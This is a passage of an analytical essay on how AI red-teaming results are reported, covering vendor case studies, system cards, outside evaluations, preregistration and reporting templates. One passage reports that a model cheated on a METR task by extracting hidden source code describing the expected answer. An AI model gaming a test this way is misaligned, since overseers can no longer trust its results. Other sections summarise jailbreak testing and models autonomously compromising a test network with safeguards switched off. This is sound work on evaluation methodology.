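Some software companies tried to control which tests the public saw. Network Associates, which made McAfee antivirus software, told customers they could not publish reviews without its consent. According to CRN's *New York Attorney General Sues Network Associates*, the state alleged that the company had cited this rule in demanding that a trade publication retract a negative review. FindLaw's *N.Y. Case Calls Software License Speech Restrictions Into Question* (2003) explains that vendors defended such rules by arguing that reviewers who ask first will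 get the latest version and write more accurate reviews.

In January 2003, a New York court held that the restriction was unenforceable and its wording deceptive. The company had to remove it and inform the attorney general before using similar language again. But Law Journal Newsletters' *e-Commerce DOCKET SHEET* (2003) reports that the court objected to a notice separate from the software's licence agreement, so the ruling left open whether the same words inside a licence would be valid. Princeton CITP's *More on Court Tossing No-Reviews EULA Clause* notes that database licences commonly banned publishing performance tests, and that researchers had considered challenging those bans but had not done so.

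The case ended one company's power to block bad reviews, but it did not address the tests that vendors run themselves and don't publish, which are the larger problem in red teaming.

### Test plans that the public can see first

Antivirus vendors and testing laboratories later agreed on rules for tests that compare products. Their joint body, the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), had a draft standard by 2017. Global Security Mag's *AMTSO Membership Approves Major Step Forward in Testing Standards* quotes an editor at the trade publication Virus Bulletin, who welcomed the standard as a help to independent testing, which he thought necessary "to verify vendors' often bold claims". By September 2018, a laboratory was planning a test under version 1.0 of the standard (Edwards, Dumitrascu and colleagues, *Q4 2018 Endpoint Protection Test Plan*, 2018).

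A recent entry shows what the standard changed. According to AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026), the laboratory MRG Effitas publicly posted its plan and notified vendors on May 20, 2026, started the test six days later, and published the results in August. The entry lists all eight products tested. Only two of the vendors had chosen to be "participants", which gives them certain rights in return for formal statements to AMTSO. The laboratory also tested the other six products, so a vendor could not keep its product off the list by declining to be a participant.

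Vendors also get set periods to comment. AMTSO's *AppEsteem UwS Handling Certification 2024 (series)* (2024) lists three such periods for a test of 24 vendors' products, along with AMTSO's confirmation that the test complied with the standard.

Readers can therefore find out that a compliant test took place, which products it covered and what the laboratory planned to do. Zscaler's case study provides none of this information. But the standard covers only the tests that laboratories submit, and vendors whose products are tested help write the rules as members of AMTSO. A public plan also can't guarantee that the attacks in a test resemble those that customers will face.

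### Complete results that every vendor can win

The evaluations run by MITRE, a US non-profit, show that vendors can be selective even when all the results are public. Since 2018, MITRE has imitated the methods of known hacking groups and recorded, step by step, what each participating product detected. It bases the steps on ATT&CK, its public catalogue of attackers' methods. MITRE publishes the results for every participant and chooses not to rank them. Vendors then publish their own rankings, often claiming "100 percent" detection.

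Several of these claims can be true at once because the vendors count different things. Suppose one product detects 90 of 100 steps, but detects ten of those only after its vendor changes the settings during the test. A second product detects 85 steps without any changes. The first vendor can advertise the most detections, and the second can advertise the most detections with the original settings. A third product, which detects 70 steps, might raise the fewest false alarms.

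MITRE's approach solved the problem of missing results, since anyone can look up the steps that a product missed. Vendors could still choose the most flattering measure, so a customer who reads only the advertisements is hardly better off. MITRE later began measuring false alarms and the number of alerts, which made it harder for a product to look good by flagging everything.

### What vendors can say in their defence

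Vendors have good reasons not to publish everything. Clients let a red team into their systems on the understanding that the findings stay private, and few would agree to a test if the vendor might announce that their assistant leaks customer records. Publishing a flaw before the client has fixed it could also attract criminals. If vendors had to name their clients, they would probably have fewer of them and find fewer flaws.

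Vendors can publish counts while keeping names and transcripts private. Zscaler could have published a table with one anonymous row per system, giving the number of attacks, the number of critical failures and whether the system was in use. With 25 or more enterprises, it would rarely identify anyone, particularly if Zscaler left out the industry and the dates. Zscaler already publishes failure rates by category, so its clients evidently do not object to all statistics.

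The other defence is speed. Vendors see problems in working systems that academic researchers cannot reach, and a careful study of a representative sample can take a year. Cisco published its test while R1 was still in the headlines, when businesses were deciding whether to use the model. Fifty prompts were enough to warn them that R1's safeguards were weak. XBOW found a previously unknown flaw in a Palo Alto Networks product that affected more than 2,000 machines. The owners of those machines needed to know at once, however many other products XBOW had attacked without success.

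Zscaler advises companies to test their AI systems before attackers do, and the failures it found are reason enough to take that advice seriously. But a company deciding how much to spend on protection needs the failure rate for systems like its own, which Zscaler's case study does not give.

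## What developers and public evaluators publish

Developers publish many of their red-team results in system cards, which they issue with a model to describe the risks they looked for, the tests they ran and the safeguards they added. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, covers three models that the company released together in July and places all three in its "High" category for both cyber and biological risk. Because the developer writes the card, it decides how much of the outside testers' work to include.

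### From a tester's notes to a system card

Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI runs its external red teaming. OpenAI first picks the areas to test and recruits testers, who may be individual experts, academic groups or specialist companies. It then chooses which version of the model they will attack, gives them instructions and an interface, and asks them to record what they find. A typical record contains the prompt, the response, the kind of harm, a risk rating and the reasons for it. Finally, OpenAI combines the records and uses them to build new tests.

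Some findings describe a problem nobody had expected. Testers of GPT-4o, for instance, found that its speech feature sometimes imitated the user's voice. Other findings lead to a fix. Testers of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, found a way around its block on sexually explicit pictures, and OpenAI strengthened the block before release. The original finding then no longer describes the released product, and only a new test can show how well the fix works.

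Ahmad and colleagues also list what a developer might disclose about a campaign: which versions the testers attacked and when, which areas they covered, their backgrounds, and selected examples that influenced decisions. The list does not include the number of testers, hours, attempts or successes, so a system card could cover everything on it without giving readers enough information to calculate a success rate.

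The choice of version determines what a test can show. This table summarises the trade-offs that Ahmad and colleagues describe:

| Version that testers attack | What they can learn | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Early model without safeguards | What the model can do before the developer restrains it | How the released product will behave, and abilities that later training brings out |
| Early model with some safeguards | Whether the model's own refusals work so far | How the released product will behave |
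| Near-final model with full safeguards | Whether filters around the model also work | Monitoring and enforcement that apply only to real users |
| Released product | How well users are protected in practice | The chance to fix a flaw before anyone can exploit it |

A breach in the first row is weak evidence that the released product is unsafe. Safeguards may hide a dangerous ability in the underlying model, so a failed attack in the last row is weak evidence that the model lacks that ability. If a card reports only "external red teaming", readers can't tell which of these tests took place.

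A model's name may not identify which version was tested. In August 2026, OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, while users of its coding tool, Codex, stayed on the July versions. Two models called GPT-5.6 Sol were then in use at once. OpenAI distinguishes them by month in its card, but a result that someone else publishes for "GPT-5.6 Sol" could refer to either.

### Tests built from old breaches

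OpenAI turns some of its testers' discoveries into automated tests, which it can rerun whenever it changes a model. According to Ahmad and colleagues, one way to do this is to have software generate more prompts from ones that people wrote. This takes little human effort, but variants of the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. If software expands 20 handwritten prompts into 1,000, and the correlation between results for variants of the same prompt is 0.3, the 1,000 prompts measure the success rate about as precisely as 64 independent ones would.

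Testing a new model on attacks chosen because they beat an old one can make the new model look safer than the old one when it isn't. Suppose 10 percent of all possible attacks succeed against each model, and half of the attacks that beat the old model also beat the new one. A developer collects 100 attacks that beat the old model and tries them on both. The old model resists none and the new one resists about 50, although the two are equally vulnerable. If the developer had instead collected attacks that beat the new model, the old one would have looked safer.

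OpenAI published a comparison of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on its own set of cyber jailbreak tests, which try to get round a model's refusal to help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and Sol refused 59 percent. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap. If each model answered every request once, the smallest set that could produce both percentages has 59 requests. Even with so few, the 95% intervals would be about 81 to 97 percent for Astra and 46 to 72 percent for Sol.

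Where the attacks came from is a bigger worry. OpenAI describes using intensive automated red teaming to find "universal" jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, and then improving its safeguards against them. If the test set contains attacks that OpenAI found by breaking Sol, or that it trained Astra to resist, the score would be a poor guide to how Astra handles new attacks. Even if Astra does as well against real attackers as it did on the test, about one request in 12 would still get through.

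### One exact fraction in nine documents

Kaur reviewed nine documents that developers issued between 2023 and 2025, including system cards and technical reports. Three came from Anthropic and two each from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Kaur found only one result with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the documents reported the correlation between related results, so readers could not calculate an effective sample size.

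Kaur calls this review preliminary and plans to publish the full audit separately. The newest of the nine documents is Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, so the review provides little evidence about current practice. Reporting has improved at least somewhat since then. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives an exact count for one attack, which failed in all 200 attempts.

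The only exact result in Kaur's review is presumably from Anthropic's 2023 card for Claude 2, which Kaur examines in detail. Anthropic tested the model on 328 prompts set aside for evaluation. A judge considered a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of them, or 1.2 percent (exact 95% confidence interval 0.33 to 3.09 percent).

However, Anthropic drew five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total. A developer needs the rate per response to know how often users will receive a harmful answer. Readers cannot calculate that rate because the card reports only how many prompts produced at least one harmful response and omits the total number of harmful responses.

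Any limits on the rate of bad responses depend on an assumption about how Anthropic combined the five responses to each prompt. If one bad response was enough to count a prompt, the four prompts produced between four and 20 bad responses, a rate of 0.24 to 1.2 percent. If Anthropic instead judged each prompt by its average response, some of the other 324 prompts could also have produced an occasional bad response, and the true rate could be above 1.2 percent.

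The five responses to a prompt are also correlated. According to the card, one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of its responses. Kaur describes this intra-cluster correlation in words, but readers need a number. If the correlation were 0.3, the 1,640 responses would provide about as much information as 745 independent ones. If all five responses to a prompt always matched, they would provide only as much as 328. Anthropic already had the data to report both the correlation and the number of harmful responses.

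### Transparency scores

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on how much they disclose. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average score in the 2025 edition was 40 out of 100. Six major developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, scored zero on disclosure of basic information about their models.

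The index's most relevant finding for red teaming is that no major developer adequately disclosed train-test overlap, which is how much of a test the model had already seen during training. A model that has learned to refuse the exact prompts in a test may still answer the same requests in different words, so a clean record could reflect memorization rather than safety.

The overall scores are less useful for judging a safety claim, because the index also covers topics like where developers get their training data. A developer could raise its score considerably without publishing any counts from red-team tests.

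Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that developers tend to disclose the least about their most important claims. Anyone can rerun a standard image-recognition test, because the images and code are public. But when a developer reports that outside experts found no dangerous increase in people's ability to make biological weapons, it almost never publishes the test protocol or explains why it chose the danger threshold.

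Their main example is Claude Mythos Preview, whose disclosure they consider unusually good. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two outside bodies, including AISI, published evaluations. Yet Anthropic withheld key sections of the risk assessment, and outsiders could not reproduce the safety results. The outside evaluations only partly made up for this. AISI reported 3 completed attacks in 10 runs, so readers could calculate an interval for one of the model's abilities, but they could not use that result to check Anthropic's other conclusions.

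### What outside evaluators add

Outside evaluators sometimes publish the uncertainty that a system card leaves out. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. The time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the model succeeds half the time.

That estimate depends on how METR treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's standard rule is to count such runs as failures. Counting them as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours, far outside the interval and beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Excluding the runs with cheating did not solve the problem either, because it removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

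The interval from 5 to 40 hours covers chance variation under one scoring rule, and the choice of rule affected the result much more than chance did. This was a test of ability rather than a red-team engagement, but the choice of rule can also affect red-team results when the team must decide whether a partial or accidental breach counts. Publishing the result under both rules lets readers see how much it depends on that choice.

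Readers need similar detail to interpret other outside reports. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that specialises in AI security, reports that the model solved 20 of 22 short hacking challenges "at least once". Readers know how many challenges there were, but the result also depends on how many tries the model had at each one. If a model succeeds at a challenge 20 percent of the time, it would have an 89 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten independent tries.

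On a harder set of tests using real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 percent of easy challenges, 30 percent of medium ones and 39 percent of hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 14, 15 and 17 percent, so it did slightly better on challenges rated harder. This may be because each level had few challenges, or because the levels reflect what people find difficult, which may differ for AI. The percentages alone can't show which explanation is right, but GPT-6 Astra's large lead at all three levels makes it very likely that it was the better hacker. Neither model solved any challenge at the highest level, "Elite", though how much this shows also depends on the number of challenges at that level.

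### "Every completed run"

In December 2026, AISI reported that both Astra models had solved its Zero Energy network "in every completed run". Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) both report that only one run, GPT-6 Astra's twelfth, did not finish, and that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped it.

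GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs, which puts the 95% lower bound on its success rate at 76 percent. Counting the missing run, which was interrupted, as a failure lowers the bound to 66 percent. That run may have been one of the harder ones, since longer runs have more time to encounter a fault, but either bound would support the same conclusion.

The phrase "every completed run" would be much more misleading if runs had stopped for reasons connected to the result. Suppose a model started 30 runs, solved the network in 11 and used up its budget in the other 19. An evaluator who called those 19 "incomplete" could truthfully report success in every completed run, although the model had succeeded in only 37 percent of the runs it started. Readers therefore need to know how many runs started and why each unfinished one stopped.

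Thesis9 and EconoTimes report that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but neither gives the number of attempts. Thesis9 also reports AISI's view that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

Some press coverage emphasised GPT-6.2 Astra's best run. The "five hours" in the title of Constantin's article refers to the fastest of the model's 12 runs, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the median run took 15.4 hours, about three times as long, and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra was slower, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429, though that is still a small sum for breaking into a company.

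The network belonged to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review the design. The models received one goal, which was to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows systems, and had to find their own way there. AISI disclosed many conditions that affect how to read the result:

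| Condition | Likely effect on the models' chance of success |
|---|---|
| AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards | Higher, because the models would otherwise refuse some steps |
| A router error let the models reach protected internal systems directly | Higher |
| Automated protection was running, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding | Higher |
| One Windows security feature was off, and the systems lacked recent updates | Higher |
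| The models had no internet access | Probably lower |
| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | Unclear, with fewer ways in but less to search |

The router error is the most important of the unintended conditions. The models were supposed to break into the company's outward-facing computers first, but the error let them skip that stage, though they still had no passwords. Thesis9 reports that, in AISI's view, the models effectively started with a foothold in the network. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

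More runs would not have fixed this, because every run used the same network with the same faulty router. The 23 successes are strong evidence that the Astra models could reliably break into this network under these conditions without human help, but much weaker evidence of how often they would succeed against real companies, particularly those whose staff would notice an intruder and respond.

These results also do not show what the public can do with GPT-6.2 Astra. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI told *The Guardian* that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the model then launched with tighter safeguards. Testing without safeguards was still reasonable, because AISI wanted to know what the model could do, and criminals may find ways around the safeguards. Measuring how well the safeguards work requires a separate test.

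AISI describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models might do more with a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide. That is right for settings like this one, but the models might do worse against a live company, where several of the conditions that helped them would be missing.

AISI also concluded that the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's safety framework. A model reaches that level if it can either develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

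Zero Energy is relevant to the second criterion. Because that criterion concerns what a model can do, even a few successes are strong evidence, and 12 out of 12 is more than enough. It is harder to judge whether a small network with no human defenders counts as a hardened target, and whether an attack that skipped the first stage counts as going from start to finish. Both questions are about the test's design, and outsiders can judge them only because AISI disclosed its mistake along with its result.

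### Which details developers have reason to withhold

Developers and evaluators have three main reasons to keep parts of a red-team test secret. The first is to prevent misuse. In one test in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the model found that programmers had fixed a possible security flaw 55 minutes before the test began. It then developed a way to break out of the version that still had the flaw. Publishing the full method immediately could have exposed anyone who had not yet installed the fix.

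The second reason is test contamination, where test material ends up in a model's training data. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, reports that the model scored 100 percent on a hacking test called ExploitBench but only 39.0 percent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The model may have learned about the older flaws in training, or the newer ones may be harder. Keeping new test questions private would rule out the first explanation.

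Trade secrets are a third reason developers may withhold red-team results. Ahmad and colleagues note that concerns about intellectual property or legal risk can make outside testing impractical, so a company may use its own staff instead. A detailed account of a test might also reveal how an unreleased model or its safeguards work.

These are good reasons to withhold prompts, attack code, transcripts and some technical details of the safeguards. They rarely apply to the number of testers, the hours they worked, the number of attempts and successes, the number of responses per prompt, the judge's error rates or the confidence interval.

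The case for publishing counts is strongest when the developer has already published a percentage. Attackers can work out from OpenAI's figure of 91.5 percent that about one request in 12 got through. Publishing the number of requests behind that figure would help readers judge its precision but give attackers almost no more information.

Developers have reason to withhold some details. A breakdown by type of attack could show criminals where a model is weakest, so a developer might publish only the total and give the breakdown to trusted reviewers. If a test involved three specialists in a small field, describing their backgrounds could identify them, but saying how many took part would not. The length of a testing campaign might reveal how long a company has had an unannounced model, though this matters much less once the model and its system card are released.

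Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that a developer should make a weaker claim when it cannot share the evidence even with confidential reviewers. Under their proposal, the developer could still report that it ran a test and explain why the details are secret, but it should not cite that test as proof that a model is below a danger threshold.

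## Preregistration and reporting standards

A tester who publishes counts after a test can still choose which counts to publish. Preregistration limits that choice. The tester writes a dated record of the test plan and the decision rule before anyone knows the results, and either publishes it or leaves it with a third party. Readers can later compare the plan with the report.

A full plan for a year of red teaming would fix seven things:

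| Item in the plan | What the tester can no longer do unnoticed |
|---|---|
| List of engagements | Leave out engagements with unwelcome results |
| Sites | Swap a resistant target for an easier one |
| Success criterion | Redefine a breach after reading the transcripts |
| Attempt budget | Keep trying until something breaks, or try too little to find anything |
| Stopping rule | Stop at the most flattering moment |
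| Decision threshold | Decide after seeing the rate whether it counts as safe |
| Promise to publish | Keep quiet about a finished engagement |

These items depend on one another. A stopping rule does little good if the tester can leave out every engagement that ended without a breach, and a promise to publish helps little if the tester can still decide what counts as a breach.

### Registering an analysis or registering every engagement

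Suppose the invented security firm writes a careful plan for each of its 12 engagements but keeps the plans private. It then publishes three breaches, each with its dated plan. Readers can check that the firm did not change its criteria for success after the fact in those three cases, but they still don't know that it ran 12 engagements.

Now suppose that the firm publishes no analysis plans, but enters each engagement in a public register before the first attack. Readers then know the total number of engagements and can work out that the firm breached between 25 and 100 percent of its clients. If the firm has also promised to publish every result, readers can see that the nine missing reports are overdue. Registering an analysis keeps the firm from changing how it interprets a result afterward, but readers can tell how many results there should be only if the firm registers every engagement.

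A public plan could reveal the test to developers or criminals. Before the test, the tester can instead publish a hash of the plan, which is a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the hash. The tester releases the plan after the test, and anyone can then check that it matches the hash. The file should include some random text, because otherwise a developer could guess likely plans and check each guess against the hash.

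Even with hashing, a firm could cheat by posting hashes of ten different plans and later revealing only the one that suited its results. To prevent this, the register has to tie one hash to each numbered engagement and set a date for revealing the plan. If even a delayed release would be dangerous, the tester could leave the sealed plan with a trusted outside body.

In the related field of antivirus testing, laboratories already publish their plans before testing, under the industry's standard. Sealed plans for AI red teaming have so far mostly been suggested rather than used.

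### The choices a plan has to close

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) gives the most detailed list of what an AI tester can adjust. The paper covers experiments on how AI agents behave, for example in negotiations or economic games, but most of the list also applies to red teaming. It has 31 choices in seven groups: the model, the software around it, the prompts, the experimental design, the processing of responses, the analysis and the reporting. For example, researchers can switch to another model version after seeing early results, give one condition more computing time, retry only the responses that failed, or calculate many measures and report the best one.

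To show how much such choices matter, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the human tendency to let an initial number pull later estimates towards it. Combining nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and the true answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. On the anchoring index, zero means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6. The results ran from below zero to above 1, so a researcher could have picked versions that showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse.

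Some of that spread reflects real differences between models and between questions rather than arbitrary choices, so it helps show when anchoring occurs. The danger is that a researcher tests nine models, reports only the three that agree, and presents their agreement as a sign of robustness.

Vaccaro's template asks researchers to record the following before they collect data:

- the exact model version, its settings and the full text of every prompt
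- the main outcome, the statistical test and the decision rule
- the instructions and version of any model that acts as judge
- how they will treat refusals and malformed responses
- how many prompts and models they tried while developing the study
- every variation they will use to check robustness, with a commitment to report them all.

The development history matters because, without it, a researcher could try many versions and register only one that works. A researcher could still do this by lying about the history, but the lie would be on record.

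Vaccaro responds to Horton and colleagues, who doubted that preregistration is worthwhile when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. The low cost is a better reason to preregister than not to. A psychologist who wants to try 50 versions of an experiment has to pay for 50 groups of participants, while an AI tester can run all 50 in an afternoon without leaving a record.

Evidence from psychology suggests that preregistration changes what researchers report. Vaccaro cites studies in which preregistered work had smaller effects and more null results than other work. Less selective reporting could explain this difference, though researchers who preregister may also be more careful or study different questions. The preregistered study of scaffolds described earlier shows that preregistration is at least feasible for large AI safety tests.

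A stronger objection from red teamers is that creative attackers cannot script their work. Vaccaro's template allows for this by letting researchers label work as exploratory, provided they keep it separate from claims they set out to test. It also allows staged plans, in which researchers set a rule in advance for choosing the next step, such as switching to harder questions if a pilot shows accuracy above 90 percent. A red team could likewise register a plan to explore freely for two weeks and then run 100 fresh trials of any attack that worked twice, without changing the attack.

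Even an entirely exploratory engagement can be registered. The entry needs the site, the dates, the time budget and a definition of a breach, none of which specifies what the testers should try. Scientific journals already use staged plans and exploratory labels, but it is an open question whether these would hamper a human red team.

### What medical registers achieved

Medicine has tried registration on a large scale. ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register, opened in 2000 and began to include results in 2008. According to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, US law now requires sponsors of certain trials to register within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and to post summary results within a year of the trial's main completion date. For red teaming, 21 days would be far too long, because a team can finish an engagement within that time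 and register it only if it likes the result.

The register worked well for one closely watched group of trials. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* compared trials of neuropsychiatric drugs from before and after the 2007 law that introduced these duties:

| | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Trials registered | 65 of 101 (64%) | 41 of 41 (100%) |
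| Results posted on the register | 10 of 101 (10%) | 41 of 41 (100%) |
| Non-positive trials left unpublished | 10 of 29 | 0 of 6 |
| Non-positive trials published with a misleading interpretation | 7 of 29 | 1 of 6 |

The improvement in registration and posting is far too large to be chance. The evidence on hidden or misleading results is weaker, because only six later trials were not positive. The share of non-positive trials with hidden or misleading results fell from 59 to 17 percent, but a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 9 percent of the time. All these trials also supported applications to a regulator that could refuse to approve the drug, which gave companies a strong reason to follow the rules.

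Reporting was much worse where the law did not require it. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that in October 2020, about 90 percent of the universities' trials that were due to report had no results on the register. The study counted only four of these roughly 1,470 trials as violations of US law, though a court ruling that year had probably increased the number. Some of the results may have appeared in journals or elsewhere. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* notes that the legal requirements also do not cover most of the register's 500,000 or more studies.

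Posting results also does not guarantee that the published article matches them. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, compared articles on late-stage trials in leading journals with their register entries and found at least one discrepancy in 74 percent of the trials. That figure does not separate small numerical differences from changes that would alter a conclusion. Outcome switching, which means replacing the planned main outcome with another, is a more serious problem, and it occurred in some of the antidepressant articles.

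*Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites earlier research in which 29.5 percent of trials had disclosed no results four years after completion. It also reports that some researchers left finished trials marked as "ongoing" in the register to avoid disclosure. A red-team register could reduce this by giving each engagement an end date and automatically flagging those that are overdue.

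Researchers could measure all these failures only because the register existed. Public tools now measure some of them continuously by tracking overdue trials. *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials* notes that a 2016 rule allowed the authorities to fine noncompliant sponsors.

A register cannot show engagements that nobody entered, so someone also has to compare it with other records. An auditor could pick some of a security firm's invoices at random and look for the matching entries. If the invented firm had registered only three of its 12 engagements, checking three invoices would have a 99.5 percent chance of exposing at least one omission. If it had left out only one, the chance would be 25 percent. An auditor using spot checks would therefore be likely to catch a vendor that hides most of its clean results, but would probably miss a single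 breach hidden by a developer.

### What the reporting formats demand

Preregistration fixes the plan, and a reporting format specifies what the tester must disclose afterwards. Government guidance is still general. NIST has drafted practices for automated benchmarks. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's ISED asks evaluators to state a test's purpose and document their methods. Four other proposals are more detailed.

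McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria for developers' reports on tests of a model's chemical and biological knowledge. A report earns one point for meeting a criterion and half a point for meeting it partly. It must give the number of questions and test runs, a measure of uncertainty, the exact model version and the safeguards that were active. It should also explain what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion, and whether the developer registered this in advance. In one invented example, a developer tells two government institutes beforehand that it will raise the model's risk level if at least three of five conditions are met, one of which is a red-team success rate of 40 percent or more.

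If a detail is too dangerous to publish, an outside body can see it and confirm that it is adequate. The standard covers benchmarks, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that it is not sufficient for red teaming. It also measures only the reporting, so a poor test can score well if the developer describes it fully.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who helped write the standard, later used it to grade reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The Claude report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19. None of the three reports included concrete conditions that would have overturned its conclusions.

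A report should disclose any change of method, because the change can affect whether a newer model appears to have improved. For example, on a virology test, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent when they had to choose a single correct answer. When the test's makers used their recommended version, which requires finding every correct answer, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent, an improvement the easier format had hidden.

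All three reports came out before the standard did, so the scores don't measure compliance with it, and current reports may be better. Reed and colleagues also chose companies whose reports were unusually detailed, so the scores probably overstate the quality of reporting across the industry in spring 2025.

Kaur's template is the closest fit for a red team that found nothing. The tester completes its 22 fields for each model and each category of harm. The fields include exact counts of trials and failures in the same unit, the number of responses per prompt, the correlation between related results, and how often the procedure catches a known flaw. The tester then states the strongest claim the design supports. If the harm may be too rare for any feasible test to rule out, the tester should say so and name the other evidence for safety.

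Kaur says laboratories already hold the data that the template requires, which is true of the counts, but a laboratory that has never run a positive control would need new tests. Kaur also wants developers to register their harm categories, sampling strategy and decision criteria before they decide on deployment. The deadline should be earlier, because this one would let a developer register after seeing the results.

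Vishwarupe and colleagues propose requiring authors who submit papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to list every safety claim in their papers and assign each to one of three tiers. For public claims, authors release everything needed to repeat the test. For controlled claims, a confidential panel sees the sensitive material and publishes a verdict. For restricted claims, no outsider sees the evidence, so the authors may mention the result only as context.

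Their worked example is an invented paper with a claim in each tier. The public claim is that refusals rose from 71 to 94 percent on a published set of prompts. The controlled claim is that the model stayed below a danger threshold on 2,400 secret prompts. The panel accepts this claim, but notes that the automated judge disagreed with human graders on about 8 percent of a sample and that the paper's analysis did not allow for this. The restricted claim is that 90 days of monitoring showed no rise in incidents. Even in this exemplary submission, the public summary omits the number of harmful responses to the 2,400 prompts, so readers have to rely on the panel.

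*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) makes the broadest proposal, with eight principles that include preregistration, reporting null results, independent verification and keeping a list of known uncertainties. Under the proposal, sensitive material can be made public, redacted, shared with vetted outsiders or released later. Whoever withholds something must log the reason and a date or condition for reviewing the decision, and the people who approved the withholding must sign.

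Navaie scored eight influential papers from 0 (absent) to 2 (fully met). These are the averages:

| Principle | Training on human preferences (4 papers) | Red teaming and safety tests (2) | Study of model internals (1) | Resistance to manipulated inputs (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Full reporting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claims in proportion to evidence | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
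| Independent verification | 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Care of data and code | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Red teaming | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Accounting for uncertainty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Relevance to decisions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two papers on red teaming and safety tests, including OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, scored well on attacking models and poorly on letting others check the work. All eight papers scored zero for full reporting. Navaie writes that independent verification was near zero in every group, but the table supports this only for the red-teaming papers.

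The scores come from a trial of the scoring method and are weak evidence about the field. Navaie picked the papers for variety and did most of the scoring, and a second person scored only three of them. In a separate pilot, one person scored all ten papers. None cited an independent replication or outside audit of its main claim, but nine discussed their limitations seriously.

The four proposals differ most in what they require before testing and in how they treat secrets:

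| | McCaslin and colleagues | Kaur | Vishwarupe and colleagues | Navaie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Chemical and biological benchmarks | Red-team tests that find nothing | Safety claims in conference papers | AI safety research |
| Numbers | Questions, runs and uncertainty | Exact counts, correlation and detection rates | Intervals for all numerical claims | Support that matches the claim |
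| Before testing | What would change the conclusion | Smallest effect the test should detect | No requirement | Hypotheses and analysis plan |
| Secrets | Outside body confirms the details | No special rule | Confidential review or a weaker claim | Four levels of release, with logged reasons |
| List of every engagement | No | No | No | No, but authors must report null results |

The last row shows the main gap for red teaming. A security vendor that ran twelve engagements could complete any of these forms perfectly for three of them and never mention the other nine.

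### The 12 engagements on one page

A short form could close that gap. The version below is for the invented firm, with made-up results. In this example, the firm found no breaches beyond the three it announced, and one client ended its test early.

| Field | Registered before testing | Reported afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Tester's interest | Sells protection for AI assistants | No change |
| Engagements | Every client test that year, entered before the first attack | 12 entered, 11 finished, 1 stopped when the client withdrew access |
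| Sites | Clients that asked for a test | 9 assistants in use, 3 in development; 6 of the 12 from one supplier |
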